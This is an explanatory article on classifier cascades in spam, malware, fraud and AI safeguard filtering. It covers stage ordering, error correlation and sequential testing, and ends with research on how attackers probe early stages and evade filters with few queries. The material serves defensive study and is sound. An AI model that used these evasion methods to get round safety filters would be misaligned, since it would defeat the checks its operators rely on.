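# How Attackers Exploit the Order of Stages in Content Classifier Cascades

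## What a classifier cascade is

A classifier cascade is a sequence of classifiers, which here are programs that label items as harmful or harmless. An item might be an email, a web page, a payment or an exchange with an AI model. Each stage either makes the final decision on an item or passes it to the next stage. Later stages are slower, more expensive to run and more accurate than early ones, and in some systems the last stage is a person. Spam, malware and fraud filters have long worked this way, and so do many of the safeguards around large AI models.

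A stage can clear an item (release it without further checks), block it (refuse it), or escalate it (send it to the next stage). Most stages have only two of these options, and which two they have greatly affects which attacks can succeed.

### Why anyone filters in stages

The most reliable test usually takes too much computing time to run on everything. For example, the reliable way to check whether a web page infects its visitors' computers is to open it in a real browser inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that the operator can wipe afterwards) and watch for signs of an attack. Canali, Cova and colleagues note in *Prophiler*, a 2011 paper about a fast filter for these pages, that this can easily take several minutes for a single address. Google was screening about a billion pages a day in 2008. Even at one minute per page, this test would have kept nearly 700,000 machines busy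 around the clock.

Google's solution, which Provos (2008) describes, was to score every page using features that took little computation, and to run the computationally intensive test only on the pages that scored worst, about one million a day. The engineers set the cut-off to fill the capacity of this second stage. At that cut-off, the first stage caught roughly 90% of the malicious pages and flagged roughly 0.1% of the harmless ones (to flag an item is to mark it as suspicious, whatever happens to it next). These figures are the stage's recall, the share of harmful items that a stage or a whole cascade catches, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags. The first stage therefore missed roughly one malicious page in ten, a share that depended heavily on the second stage's capacity.

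A cascade is attractive when the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, is low. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud in the European Economic Area at around 0.002% of the value of transactions in 2024, or €2 in every €100,000, though the share by number of payments may differ. At a base rate near that, an operator who runs the good test on every item spends almost the whole budget on harmless ones.

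### The face detector

The best-known cascade comes from computer vision. Viola and Jones (2001) designed it to find faces in images fast enough for live video, and described it in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. Their program moved a window across the image, at every position and size, and tested each window for a face. Their companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, reports about 50,000 such windows in a typical image and at most a few dozen faces.

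The first stage used just two features, which both compare the brightness of the eye region with its surroundings, and took about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones lowered its threshold until it passed every face in their validation set, even though it then also passed 40% of the windows without one. The program permanently rejected windows that failed and sent the rest to a slightly more complex second stage, and so on through 38 stages with more than 6,000 features in all. A real face had to go through all 38, but faces were so rare that this added little to the total computation. On a test set with 507 faces among 75 million windows, the program computed an average of ten features per window.

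An earlier face detector by Rowley and colleagues already used prescreening, with a fast neural network picking out candidates for a slower one. Viola and Jones credit this work and report that their own detector ran about 15 times faster. In the longer 2004 journal version of their paper, they tested whether staging reduced accuracy by comparing a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers. The two were about equally accurate, and the cascade was nearly ten times as fast.

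The journal version also shows why weak stages are useful. A cascade's recall is the product of its stages' recalls, and its false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates. Ten stages that each catch 99% of faces and wrongly pass 30% of non-face windows will together catch about 90% of faces and wrongly pass about six non-face windows in a million. These products hold only if each stage's rates are measured on the examples that reach it, which are harder than typical examples because earlier stages have already removed the easy ones.

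### How email, malware and payment filters use stages

Email systems tend to check the sender before the message. Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* lists sender reputation, malware scanning, the customer's own rules and content filtering, in that order, and the reputation check stops most spam. Malware filters like the one Canali and colleagues built first read a page's code without running it, then run only the pages that look suspicious. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), describes five successive layers in payment systems: the terminal's check of PIN and balance, blocking rules, scoring rules, a statistical model, and investigators who phone cardholders and can get through only a few alerts a day.

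Email is an exception to the pattern that harmful content is rare. According to the documentation of Postfix, a mail server program, most email is spam, and hijacked home computers send most of that spam. Postfix's four layers also use the cheaper defences first. Its first layer and Google's both save money by handling the most common kind of traffic, but Postfix's blocks that traffic while Google's clears it.

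### Two ways to combine stages

*Learning Tree-Structured Detection Cascades for Heterogeneous Networks of Embedded Devices* (Dadkhahi, 2016) defines the classical cascade as one that classifies an item as positive only if every stage does. A filter built this way is an all-must-flag cascade. It blocks an item only if every stage flags it, so a harmful item gets through if any stage misses it. Google's search for malicious pages worked like this. Microsoft's email filter is an any-can-block cascade, in which each stage can block an item on its own, so a harmful item must get past all of them.

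Payment systems mix the two. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, explains that the terminal and the blocking rules can each refuse a payment within milliseconds, before authorisation. The scoring rules and the statistical model check payments that have already gone through, and mostly just raise alerts for investigators.

The same two classifiers behave very differently under the two rules. Suppose the first has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and the second has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01, each measured on the full traffic. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one on an item doesn't change the probability that the other is wrong about it.

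In an all-must-flag cascade both must flag a harmful item to stop it, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Both must also be wrong about a harmless item to block it, with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. In an any-can-block cascade a harmful item gets through only if both miss it, with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so recall is 0.995. A harmless item gets through only if neither flags it, with probability 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so the false positive rate is 0.0595. For a million items of which 1,000 are harmful, that comes to:

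| | All-must-flag | Any-can-block |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.855 | 0.995 |
| False positive rate | 0.0005 | 0.0595 |
| Harmful items missed | 145 | 5 |
| Harmless items blocked | about 500 | about 59,400 |

The any-can-block cascade has much higher recall, but it blocks about 60 harmless items for every harmful one it catches, which few businesses could accept. If most traffic is harmless, an any-can-block design therefore needs stages that are almost never wrong when they flag something. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues set this requirement for the blocking rules in payment systems, and Microsoft lists a service commitment of fewer than one false positive in 250,000 for its email filter.

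### When stages make the same mistakes

The stages' errors are probably seldom independent, though assuming they are simplifies the arithmetic. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will tend to misclassify the same items.

Of 1,000 harmful items, the stage with recall 0.95 catches 950 and the stage with recall 0.90 catches 900. If their errors are independent, both stages catch 855 of the same items, so the all-must-flag cascade has recall 0.855 and the any-can-block cascade has recall 0.995. If the overlap is as large as possible, the stronger stage catches all 900 items that the weaker one catches. The all-must-flag cascade's recall then rises to its maximum of 0.90, and the any-can-block cascade's recall falls to its minimum of 0.95 because the weaker stage adds nothing. The two recalls always add up to 1.85, so more overlap raises the first by as much as it lowers the second.

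The change is easier to see in misses than in recall. Misses fall from 145 to 100 for the all-must-flag cascade and rise from 5 to 50 for the any-can-block cascade. Estimating the strength of a layered defence by multiplying the layers' miss rates could therefore understate the misses by a factor of ten, even with only two layers. Shared false alarms can similarly raise the all-must-flag cascade's false positive rate twentyfold, from 0.0005 to 0.01.

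Stages that examine different things should share fewer errors, and tests of a single stage provide some evidence of this. The fast filter of Canali and colleagues contains three models, for a page's HTML, scripts and address, and flags the page if any of them does. In tests on the training data, the three models missed 20.5%, 21.4% and 9.6% of malicious pages. If their errors were independent, the combined filter would miss 0.42%, the product of those rates. It missed 0.54% of malicious pages in a second set of 153,115 pages, so the errors look close to independent. The match could be luck, though, because the two sets of pages clearly differed. The combined false positive rate was 10.4% on the second set, while the three models' rates on the training data add up to only 3.3%.

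### A cascade in numbers

A service might receive 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful. Stage one uses little compute and can only clear an item or escalate it to stage two. It escalates 50,000 items, including 800 of the harmful ones. Stage two uses a lot of compute and can clear or block, and it blocks 760 of those 800. The cascade's overall recall is therefore 76%.

That figure is the product of 0.80 and 0.95. Multiplying them doesn't require assuming that the two stages are independent, because the 0.95 applies only to items that reach stage two. Of those items, 1.6% are harmful, compared with 0.1% of the original traffic.

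Stage one lets 200 harmful items through and stage two lets 40 through. Even a perfect stage two would raise overall recall only to 80%, because in an all-must-flag design the 200 items that stage one cleared never reach stage two.

A false alarm at stage one does much less harm than a miss. Stage one escalates 49,200 harmless items, and each takes one run of the resource-intensive stage-two test, which can still clear it. Canali and colleagues say the same of their own filter: a malicious page that it passes as benign is dropped immediately, while a benign page that it flags only wastes some analysis time. They therefore let it flag freely. Over 60 days and nearly 19 million pages, it forwarded 14.3%, or about 45,000 pages a day, of which the more intensive analysis confirmed fewer than 2,000 as malicious. This was still 85.7% less work than analysing every page.

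In an any-can-block cascade, by contrast, a false alarm at stage one is final, but later stages can still catch what stage one misses. Designers therefore need to consider the combination rule when choosing each test's position and sensitivity, along with the usual advice to start with tests that take little compute and settle many items.

### Adversaries who adapt

Unlike faces in a photograph, spammers and fraudsters adapt to get past a detector. An adaptive adversary observes how a filter behaves and changes what they submit in response.

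*Russian Web Spam Evolution* (Pevtsov and Volkov, 2013) describes a long contest between spammers and Yandex, the Russian search engine. Yandex crawled more than three billion documents a day. Its fast classification system could process 200,000 documents a second, but it ran the scripts and rendered the full page for only some documents, because doing so was slower. As Yandex became good at analysing text, links and clicks, spammers evaded the fast analysis by moving to content that appears only after a page's scripts have run, which ordinary indexing of the HTML usually misses.

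Every recall figure above therefore depends on the population of harmful items as well as on the stage. A recall of 0.80 holds only while that population stays roughly the same. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that many learning methods assume the data a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data, and that an attacker with some control over either can easily break this assumption.

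Their paper also sets out the standard division of attacks by what the attacker can influence. In an exploratory attack, the classifier is already trained. The attacker sends it new items, perhaps watches its decisions, and exploits the mistakes it already makes, as when a spammer disguises a message until it gets through. In a causative attack, the attacker influences the training data and so changes which mistakes the classifier makes. For example, a spammer might send harmless-looking mail that resembles a planned campaign, hoping the filter will next be trained on it. This works only if the operator trains on the attacker's items, and careful labelling by hand makes it harder because the attacker then cannot choose the labels.

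Barreno and colleagues also divide attacks by their aim. Integrity attacks are meant to get harmful items through the filter, and availability attacks are meant to make it refuse harmless ones. Their example of an availability attack is a merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's customers. Either kind can target one item or a broad class of them. In the cascade with 1,000 harmful items, an attacker using an exploratory integrity attack tries to get an item into the 200 that stage one clears, while one using a causative integrity attack tries to increase that number.

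## How stages are ordered to save cost

An operator with several tests usually orders them to spend as little as possible per item. If the tests are independent, a simple rule achieves this. *Algorithms for Distributional and Adversarial Pipelined Filter Ordering Problems* (Condon, Deshpande and colleagues, 2009) states the rule for databases, where a search has several conditions and the program discards a record at the first condition it fails. Researchers in fault detection and machine learning have studied the same problem under other names, and Condon and colleagues credit the solution to several earlier groups.

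### The cost per settled item

The rule uses each test's cost, c, and its continuation probability, p, which is the chance that the test leaves an item unsettled and passes it to the next test. The test settles a share 1 − p of the items it receives. The expected cost per item is lowest when the tests run in increasing order of c/(1 − p), which is a test's average cost for each item it settles.

Suppose an operator has three independent tests:

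| Test | Cost | Share of items settled | Cost per settled item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 2 |
| C | 4 | 40% | 10 |
| B | 10 | 90% | 11.1 |

In the order A, C, B, every item goes through A, half go on to C, and 60% of those (30% of the total) go on to B. The expected cost per item is 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.0. In the order A, B, C, it is 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 6.2. The other four orders cost between 7.6 and 10.5, and running all three tests on every item would cost 15. Most of the saving comes from putting A first, and the order of B and C after it changes the total by only about 3%.

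Sorting by cost alone would give the same order here, but not always. If C settled 30% of items instead of 40%, its cost per settled item would be 13.3. The order A, B, C would still cost 6.2, while A, C, B would cost 6.5, so B should run before C even though B costs two and a half times as much. Sorting by the share of items settled is worse in this example because it puts B first, which raises the cost to 10.3.

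The same arithmetic shows whether a prefilter saves computation. A final test that settles every item has p = 0, so its computation per settled item equals its computation per item. If that is 100 units, a prefilter that uses 1 unit per item saves computation as long as it settles more than 1% of items. The web page filter of Canali and colleagues settled 85.7% of pages, so it would have saved computation as long as it used less than 85.7% of what the full analysis used per page. This standard is easy to meet, which helps explain why prefilters are so common.

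### Why the rule works

The proof compares two neighbouring tests, i and j, in any order of tests. Let R be the share of items that reach this pair. Running i first costs R(cᵢ + pᵢcⱼ) per item, and running j first costs R(cⱼ + pⱼcᵢ). Swapping them changes no other cost, because earlier tests receive the same items as before and later tests receive a share Rpᵢpⱼ either way. Running i first is therefore cheaper when

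cᵢ + pᵢcⱼ < cⱼ + pⱼcᵢ

Collecting the terms in each cost gives cᵢ(1 − pⱼ) < cⱼ(1 − pᵢ), and dividing both sides by (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ) gives

cᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) < cⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)

If a list of tests isn't sorted by this ratio, at least one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the cost. Repeating such swaps eventually sorts the whole list, so sorting gives the lowest cost. In the example, half of all items reach B and C. Each of these items costs an average of 10.4 if B runs first and 10 if C does, so running C first saves 0.2 per item when averaged over all items.

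The proof assumes independence when it treats pᵢ as a fixed number. Each test must settle the same share of items regardless of which tests have already run.

### Tests that settle the same items

Tests that look for similar things often settle the same items. Suppose C still settles 40% of all traffic, but A also settles most of those items, so C settles only 10% of what A leaves. After A has run, C costs 4/0.1 = 40 per settled item. If B still settles 90% of what A leaves, the order A, C, B now costs 7.5, while A, B, C still costs 6.2.

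Babu, Motwani and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters*, studied this problem for programs that filter continuous streams of data, such as network traffic. They replace each test's overall settling rate with a conditional rate, which is the share of the items left by earlier tests that it settles. This rate depends on which tests ran earlier, so a test no longer has a single ratio to sort by. Eight tests have 1,024 conditional rates, because each test has one for every set of other tests that could run before it.

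Finding the order that uses the least computation is then NP-hard, which means no known method is guaranteed to find it in reasonable time when there are many tests. Twenty tests can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. This difficulty seldom matters for a content filter with four stages, because an operator can compare all 24 orders.

Babu and colleagues use a greedy method that, at each step, picks the test that settles the largest share of the remaining items per unit of cost. If the tests are independent, this produces the same order as the c/(1 − p) rule. If they aren't, the cost of the resulting order is at most four times that of the best one. The bound is tighter for smaller numbers of tests, at 2.35 times for 20 tests and 2.8 times for 200. In experiments, the method usually found the best order.

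Wrongly assuming independence can require much more computation. In an example from the same paper, all the filters take the same amount of computation, and all but one drop the same 51% of items. The remaining filter drops the other 49%. Sorting by overall drop rate puts that filter last, so almost half of the items pass through every redundant filter before the last one drops them. With ten filters, each item goes through 5.41 of them on average. The greedy method runs the filter that drops the 49% second and needs only 1.49 filters per item on average, however many redundant ones there are.

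### Updating the order on live traffic

Settling rates change as traffic changes, so an order that needed little computation last month may need much more now. Babu and colleagues' system re-estimates the rates while it runs. It sometimes runs the remaining filters on an item that one filter has already dropped, and records which of them would also have dropped it. Otherwise, an item that the first filter drops would provide no information about the others. In most of the experiments, the system did this for 1% of dropped items and kept the latest 1,000 records.

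The system changes the order when these records show that a later filter would settle more items per unit of compute in an earlier filter's position than that filter does. It ignores small differences because it might otherwise keep switching between two orders that use nearly the same compute. Checking the current order of eight filters requires only 35 of the 1,024 conditional rates.

The extra runs took less than 1% of running time with three filters and 1% sampling, but about 13% with eight filters and 5% sampling. Babu and colleagues also tried a version that examines only one filter at a time, which has less overhead but takes longer to detect a change. This version was faster overall than the full one when the filters' behaviour changed rarely, but slower when it changed often. All these experiments used artificial filters with settling rates that the researchers chose, so they measure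 how well the method tracks known changes but not how often real traffic changes.

### Adding up evidence

In the cascades described so far, a test's result is discarded if it doesn't settle the item. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps this evidence. It makes repeated observations of the same kind and stops as soon as their combined evidence is strong enough to decide.

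The test decides between two hypotheses, for instance that a traffic source is harmful or that it is harmless. After each observation, it computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything observed so far if the source is harmful, divided by the probability of the same observations if it is harmless. If the observations are independent, this is the product of the likelihood ratios of the individual observations. The test flags the source and stops if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, clears the source and stops if the ratio falls to a lower threshold, and otherwise takes another observation.

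The thresholds depend only on the recall r and the false positive rate f that the operator wants:

upper threshold = r/f

lower threshold = (1 − r)/(1 − f)

A recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.01 give thresholds of 99 and 1/99. To derive the upper formula, call the upper threshold U. Any series of observations that ends there is at least U times as probable from a harmful source as from a harmless one. The probabilities of all such series add up to the recall for a harmful source and the false positive rate for a harmless one. The recall is therefore at least U times the false positive rate, so U is at most r/f. The lower formula follows in the same way.

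These formulas are slightly inexact because the ratio usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives a special case in which the ratio always lands exactly on a threshold and the error rates match the formulas. The discrepancy is small when the targets are strict. With the targets above, the actual false positive rate can't exceed 0.0101.

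Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the source is harmful or harmless. The MIT notes describe this result as unexpectedly strong, because even a test that takes longer over harmful sources can't decide faster on average about harmless ones without raising an error rate.

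The theorem requires each hypothesis to have a fixed distribution, with observations that are independent and identically distributed under both hypotheses (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024). *Beyond boundaries*, their review of the field, also describes a weaker result that Lai proved in 1981 for observations that depend on one another or change over time. If the evidence still builds up at a stable average rate, Wald's test comes close to the optimum as the permitted error rates approach zero.

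Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated how many fewer observations the test needs than one that fixes their number in advance. They modelled the evidence as a continuous random path, which approximates many small observations. When the two permitted error rates are equal, the average saving is always between 36% and 75%. It is 51% if the test must be right 95% of the time and 58% if it must be right 99% of the time.

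Content filters are usually set to allow a much higher rate of misses than of false alarms. The formulas of Doerks and colleagues give a saving of about 86% on harmless sources and 34% on harmful ones, for a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of one in 250,000 (the limit in Microsoft's email commitment). The savings differ because the test can clear a source on fairly weak evidence but needs strong evidence to flag one. This suits a service whose traffic is mostly harmless, since most of its work is clearing sources.

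### Detecting port scans

Wald's test has a well-known use in network security. Before attacking a site, intruders often scan it by trying to connect to many of its addresses in search of vulnerable machines. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applies the test to identify scanners after as few attempts as possible. The method relies on the fact that ordinary visitors usually know which machine they want, while scanners guess, so most of their attempts fail.

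The test observes whether an outside computer's first attempt to reach each local machine succeeds. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of these attempts succeed for harmless computers and 20% for scanners, so each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each success divides it by 4. The test flags a computer as a scanner when the ratio reaches their upper threshold of 99. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64 and four give 256, so flagging a computer takes at least four attempts. Wald's approximate formula predicts an average of 5.4 attempts for scanners.

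They ran the test on recorded traffic from two research laboratories and compared it with two existing intrusion detection systems, Bro and Snort, which count how many addresses a visitor contacts. The results for one day at the larger site, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, were:

| | Wald's test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners caught | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Flagged computers that were scanners | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |
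| Average addresses contacted before detection | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

At the smaller site, Wald's test caught 99.2% of scanners and the other two systems caught 2.9% each. None of the three raised false alarms. The average of 4.1 attempts is lower than the predicted 5.4, probably because many real scanners failed on every attempt instead of on 80% of them.

The recall figures are weaker evidence than the speed figures. The comparison counted 813 computers at Berkeley as scanners. Bro had identified 121 of them, and Wald's test also caught all of these. Jung and colleagues classed the other 692 as probable scanners because at least 80% of the machines each one tried to reach didn't respond. Their test uses the same feature, and they acknowledge that the argument is "nearly circular". Bro's low recall comes entirely from these 692 computers.

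The test wrongly flagged 30 of 2,811 harmless computers at Berkeley, close to the 1% target, and almost all of these were web crawlers or proxies (machines that relay other people's traffic). The assumed success rates fit later networks less well, because laptops and wireless connections had made services come and go, so harmless visitors' connections failed more often. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, ran the test on newer traffic from two sites and judged that 19% to 50% of the sources it flagged were false positives. When they changed the test to ignore failed connections to services that had recently been available, 29% of the false positives disappeared at one site and 77% at the other.

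The test is sensitive to these rates. It flags a visitor whose failures exceed their successes by four before the reverse happens. A harmless visitor who succeeds 80% of the time has about a 0.4% chance of being flagged, while one who succeeds 60% of the time has about a 16% chance. The thresholds are calculated from the assumed distributions, so the nominal false positive rate stays at about 1% even if those distributions are wrong.

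This happened without anyone trying to defeat the test. Scanners can also change their own behaviour, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that evading their test is "not so difficult".

### What order cannot change

Reordering stages often doesn't change what a cascade blocks. If an item stays the same throughout and each stage would make the same decision about it in any position, the order doesn't affect whether all of the stages, or at least one, would flag it. All-must-flag and any-can-block cascades therefore have the same recall and false positive rate in any order. Likewise, if A, B and C can only clear or escalate items, they leave the same 3% unsettled in all six orders.

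An attacker who submits one fixed item and learns nothing from the result gains nothing from the order of the stages. Order affects security indirectly. A quick refusal may reveal that an early stage made the decision. Later stages receive only the items that earlier stages escalate, and are often trained only on those items. Some items, such as web pages, can change between stages.

Stage order can change the result even for a fixed item if one stage can clear items outright and another can block them, because the first stage to settle the item determines the result. For example, a malicious attachment from a trusted sender gets through if the sender check runs first and can clear the message, but not if the malware scan runs first.

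Order can also matter when stages pass their scores forward. In the port-scan test, the likelihood ratios for four failures and four successes multiply to exactly 1 in any order, but if all four observations of one kind come first, the test stops before using the other four. More generally, a later stage that takes an earlier stage's score as an input may produce a different result without it.

Finally, a stage's decisions may depend on its position because of how the operator set it up. Operators often train or tune a stage on the items that reach it, so it would have learned something different elsewhere in the cascade. The capacity of the next stage has a similar effect. Google's first stage could have escalated more pages if the second stage had been able to process more.

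### What the cost rule assumes

Besides independence, the c/(1 − p) rule assumes that the operator can run the tests in any order, but some tests need information that isn't available at the start. For example, an investigator can't ask a cardholder about a payment before it is attempted.

The rule also assumes that the goal is to minimize total work. This is reasonable when all the stages share the same machines, but if each stage has its own, the slowest stage can limit the whole system's throughput. Condon and colleagues note that the best single order for throughput then starts with the stage that can handle the most items per second, regardless of the share of items each stage settles.

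The two aims can conflict. In the version of the example where C settles only 30% of items, the cheapest order runs B before C. Suppose C can handle 250 items a second, B can handle 100, and A has plenty of capacity. In the cheapest order, half of all items reach B, so the system can accept at most 200 items a second. With C before B, only 35% reach B, and the system can accept about 285. Condon and colleagues show that sending different items through the stages in different orders can sometimes raise throughput further.

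The operator must also know the costs and settling rates, which must be reasonably stable and must not depend on the chosen order. Condon and colleagues distinguish these problems from adversarial ones, in which an opponent controls which items pass which tests and choosing the order becomes a game.

The most important assumption for security is about the source of the settling rates. Operators measure these rates on traffic that is nearly all harmless, so they contain almost no information about harmful items. In the earlier cascade with a million items, stage one settled 950,000, including 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If it had cleared all 1,000 harmful items, it would have settled 950,800, and its cost per settled item would have fallen by slightly less than 0.1%. The rule would therefore rank a stage that catches no harmful items very slightly ahead of one that catches 80% of them.

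Reordering stages to save work doesn't lower recall if the set of stages is fixed and their decisions don't depend on their position. But using the same calculation to decide whether to add a prefilter, or how many items it should clear, can lower recall. Adding a stage to an all-must-flag cascade can never raise recall and usually lowers it, yet the calculation includes only the work saved. Google's first stage settled about 99.9% of pages, so by this calculation it would have been well worth adding however many malicious pages it missed.

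## What attackers learn by probing an early stage

The order of the stages can help an attacker who submits items one at a time and uses each result to choose the next item.

### Probing, guessing and inside knowledge

Probing means submitting items to learn from the responses how a classifier decides. For example, a spammer might send messages to their own account at a public email service and check which ones arrive. Barreno and colleagues call this kind of attack exploratory.

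Probing differs from guessing in that the attacker uses the responses. Someone who sends a thousand variants of a message hoping that one gets through is guessing, unless they study which variants got through before writing the next one. An insider who has the classifier's code or rules doesn't need responses at all. *AdvQDet* (2024), a paper on detecting probes, describes another option, which is to develop an attack against a similar classifier and then try it on the real one. This needs few probes but works only if the two classifiers make the same mistakes.

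### The cheapest item that gets through

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many probes an attacker needs. Earlier work had assumed that attackers know the classifier perfectly, which is rarely true. In Lowd and Meek's model, the attacker starts with one item that the classifier flags and one that it doesn't, and can then submit any other item to learn whether the classifier flags it. Each submission counts as one query.

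The attacker also has an ideal item b, such as the email that would sell the most, and any change to it makes it less useful. An item x with features x₁ to xₙ has the cost

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − b₁| + a₂|x₂ − b₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − bₙ|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for instance, would cost more than removing most other words.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any item that the classifier doesn't flag. The attacker tries to find an unflagged item whose cost is at most k times this minimum, where k might be 1.1 or 2. This is easier than copying the classifier, because the attacker doesn't need to know how it treats most other items.

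Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers k-learnable if some method always achieves this goal with a polynomial number of queries. The polynomial can depend on the number of features and on the length of the written descriptions of the classifier and the two starting items. If n is the number of features, doubling n only quadruples a polynomial such as n², while an exponential such as 2ⁿ soon exceeds the number of queries anyone could send.

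### Results for linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the item if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters worked this way in 2005. Lowd and Meek prove that if the features can take any numerical value, linear classifiers are (1 + ε)-learnable for every ε above zero, which means the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like.

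The problem is this easy partly because the attacker needs to change only one feature. Suppose an item's total is 6 above the threshold. Each unit of change in feature A lowers the total by 3 and costs 1, and each unit of change in feature B lowers it by 4 and costs 2. Lowering the total to the threshold costs 2 if the attacker changes only A, 3 if the attacker changes only B, and something in between if the attacker changes both.

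Words in an email are harder to work with, because each is either present or absent and the attacker can change it only once. Lowd and Meek prove that for such features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the result is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large classifier. But if all changes count equally, an attacker who doesn't know which features matter can still find an unflagged item with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a polynomial number of queries.

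Lowd and Meek tested this result on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, which they trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could mostly change only words from a limited list. The median number of queries needed to disguise one message was:

| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
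|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

The attacker disguised messages with close to the fewest possible word changes. The median number of changes was 11% to 17% above the minimum, depending on the filter and the word list, and no message needed more than 50% above it. The medians exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the filter's verdict. These made up 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. The worst run took about 6.5 million queries. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and note that an attacker who knows more about email could use far fewer queries.

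### Beyond linear classifiers

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the theory to the larger family of convex-inducing classifiers, in which either the flagged items or the unflagged items form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For linear classifiers, both sets are convex.

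This family includes some whole cascades whose stages are all linear and use the same features. If the cascade blocks only items that every stage flags, the blocked set is convex, and if any single stage can block an item, the cleared set is convex. The theory therefore applies to both kinds of cascade.

The number of queries depends on which set is convex. Let D be the number of features, and let G be the ratio between the highest and lowest values that the minimum cost could have, given what the attacker knows at the start. To get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, the attacker has to halve the remaining uncertainty L times, where

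L = log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε)), rounded up

If the flagged set is convex and costs add up as in Lowd and Meek's formula, 2DL queries are always enough, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than D. For example, if G is 100 and the attacker wants to get within 10% of the minimum cost, L is 6. With 1,000 features, 12,000 queries are then enough, and at least 1,000 are needed to guarantee success.

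If only the unflagged set is convex, the number of queries the known method needs grows roughly as D⁵, which is a quadrillion for 1,000 features. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for any-can-block cascades, although nobody has shown that an attacker needs that many queries.

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on both the classifier and how the attacker measures an item's difference from the ideal item. Suppose the flagged set is convex but the attacker measures this difference as straight-line distance. Nelson and colleagues prove that the number of queries then grows exponentially with the number of features, D, in the worst case. With 100 features, finding an unflagged item within 50% of the minimum distance can take more than three trillion queries.

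Both papers assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them. They also assume that the classifier doesn't change and always gives the same answer to the same item. Real attackers have to submit actual emails or web pages, which are often hard to construct with a chosen set of feature values. Nelson and colleagues add that responses may be noisy or only partly visible, so the bounds apply to an attacker in an unusually good position.

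### Are early stages the most exposed?

Attackers probably learn more about early stages than about later ones, because early stages are simple, receive every probe, and return results quickly, and some run on the user's own device.

Simple classifiers often take fewer queries to probe, but not always. Lowd and Meek give the example of a short rule that flags everything except two items. An attacker who knows only the item that suits them less can find the better one only by luck or by trying an exponential number of items. One of their two spam filters also took more than twice as many queries as the other, though both were equally simple. A simple check can also use a feature that attackers can't easily change. For example, a thief who knows how a payment terminal checks a PIN still needs the right number.

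Every probe reaches the first stage, and many may also reach the second. In the earlier cascade with a million items, stage one escalates only 5% of all traffic but 80% of the harmful items. If an attacker's probes resemble those harmful items, about four in five reach stage two as well. The first stage is more exposed in an any-can-block cascade, because the items it blocks never reach stage two, so an attacker has to get past stage one to learn about stage two. In an all-must-flag cascade, an attacker who gets an item cleared at stage one doesn't need to learn about the later stages.

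Fast answers let an attacker send more probes in the same time, though the attacker may run out of accounts or money first. Fast answers can also reveal which stage made the decision. For example, mail servers can refuse a message at several points in the exchange with the sender. *Email Greylisting*, an internet standard (Kucherawy and Crocker, 2012), points out that the server knows only the sender's IP address when the connection opens. A sender refused at that point can tell that the message's content played no part. The operator could hide this by sending every refusal at the end of the exchange, but would then have to receive and store whole messages, losing much of the saving from checking the address first.

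An early stage is most clearly vulnerable when it runs on the user's device, because an attacker can inspect the classifier directly instead of probing it. Liang, Su and colleagues reported in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016) that they could alter all 100 phishing pages they tested to escape the filter built into Google's Chrome browser. Chrome asked Google's servers about a page only if this filter flagged it, so a page that escaped the filter also avoided the server's more thorough check.

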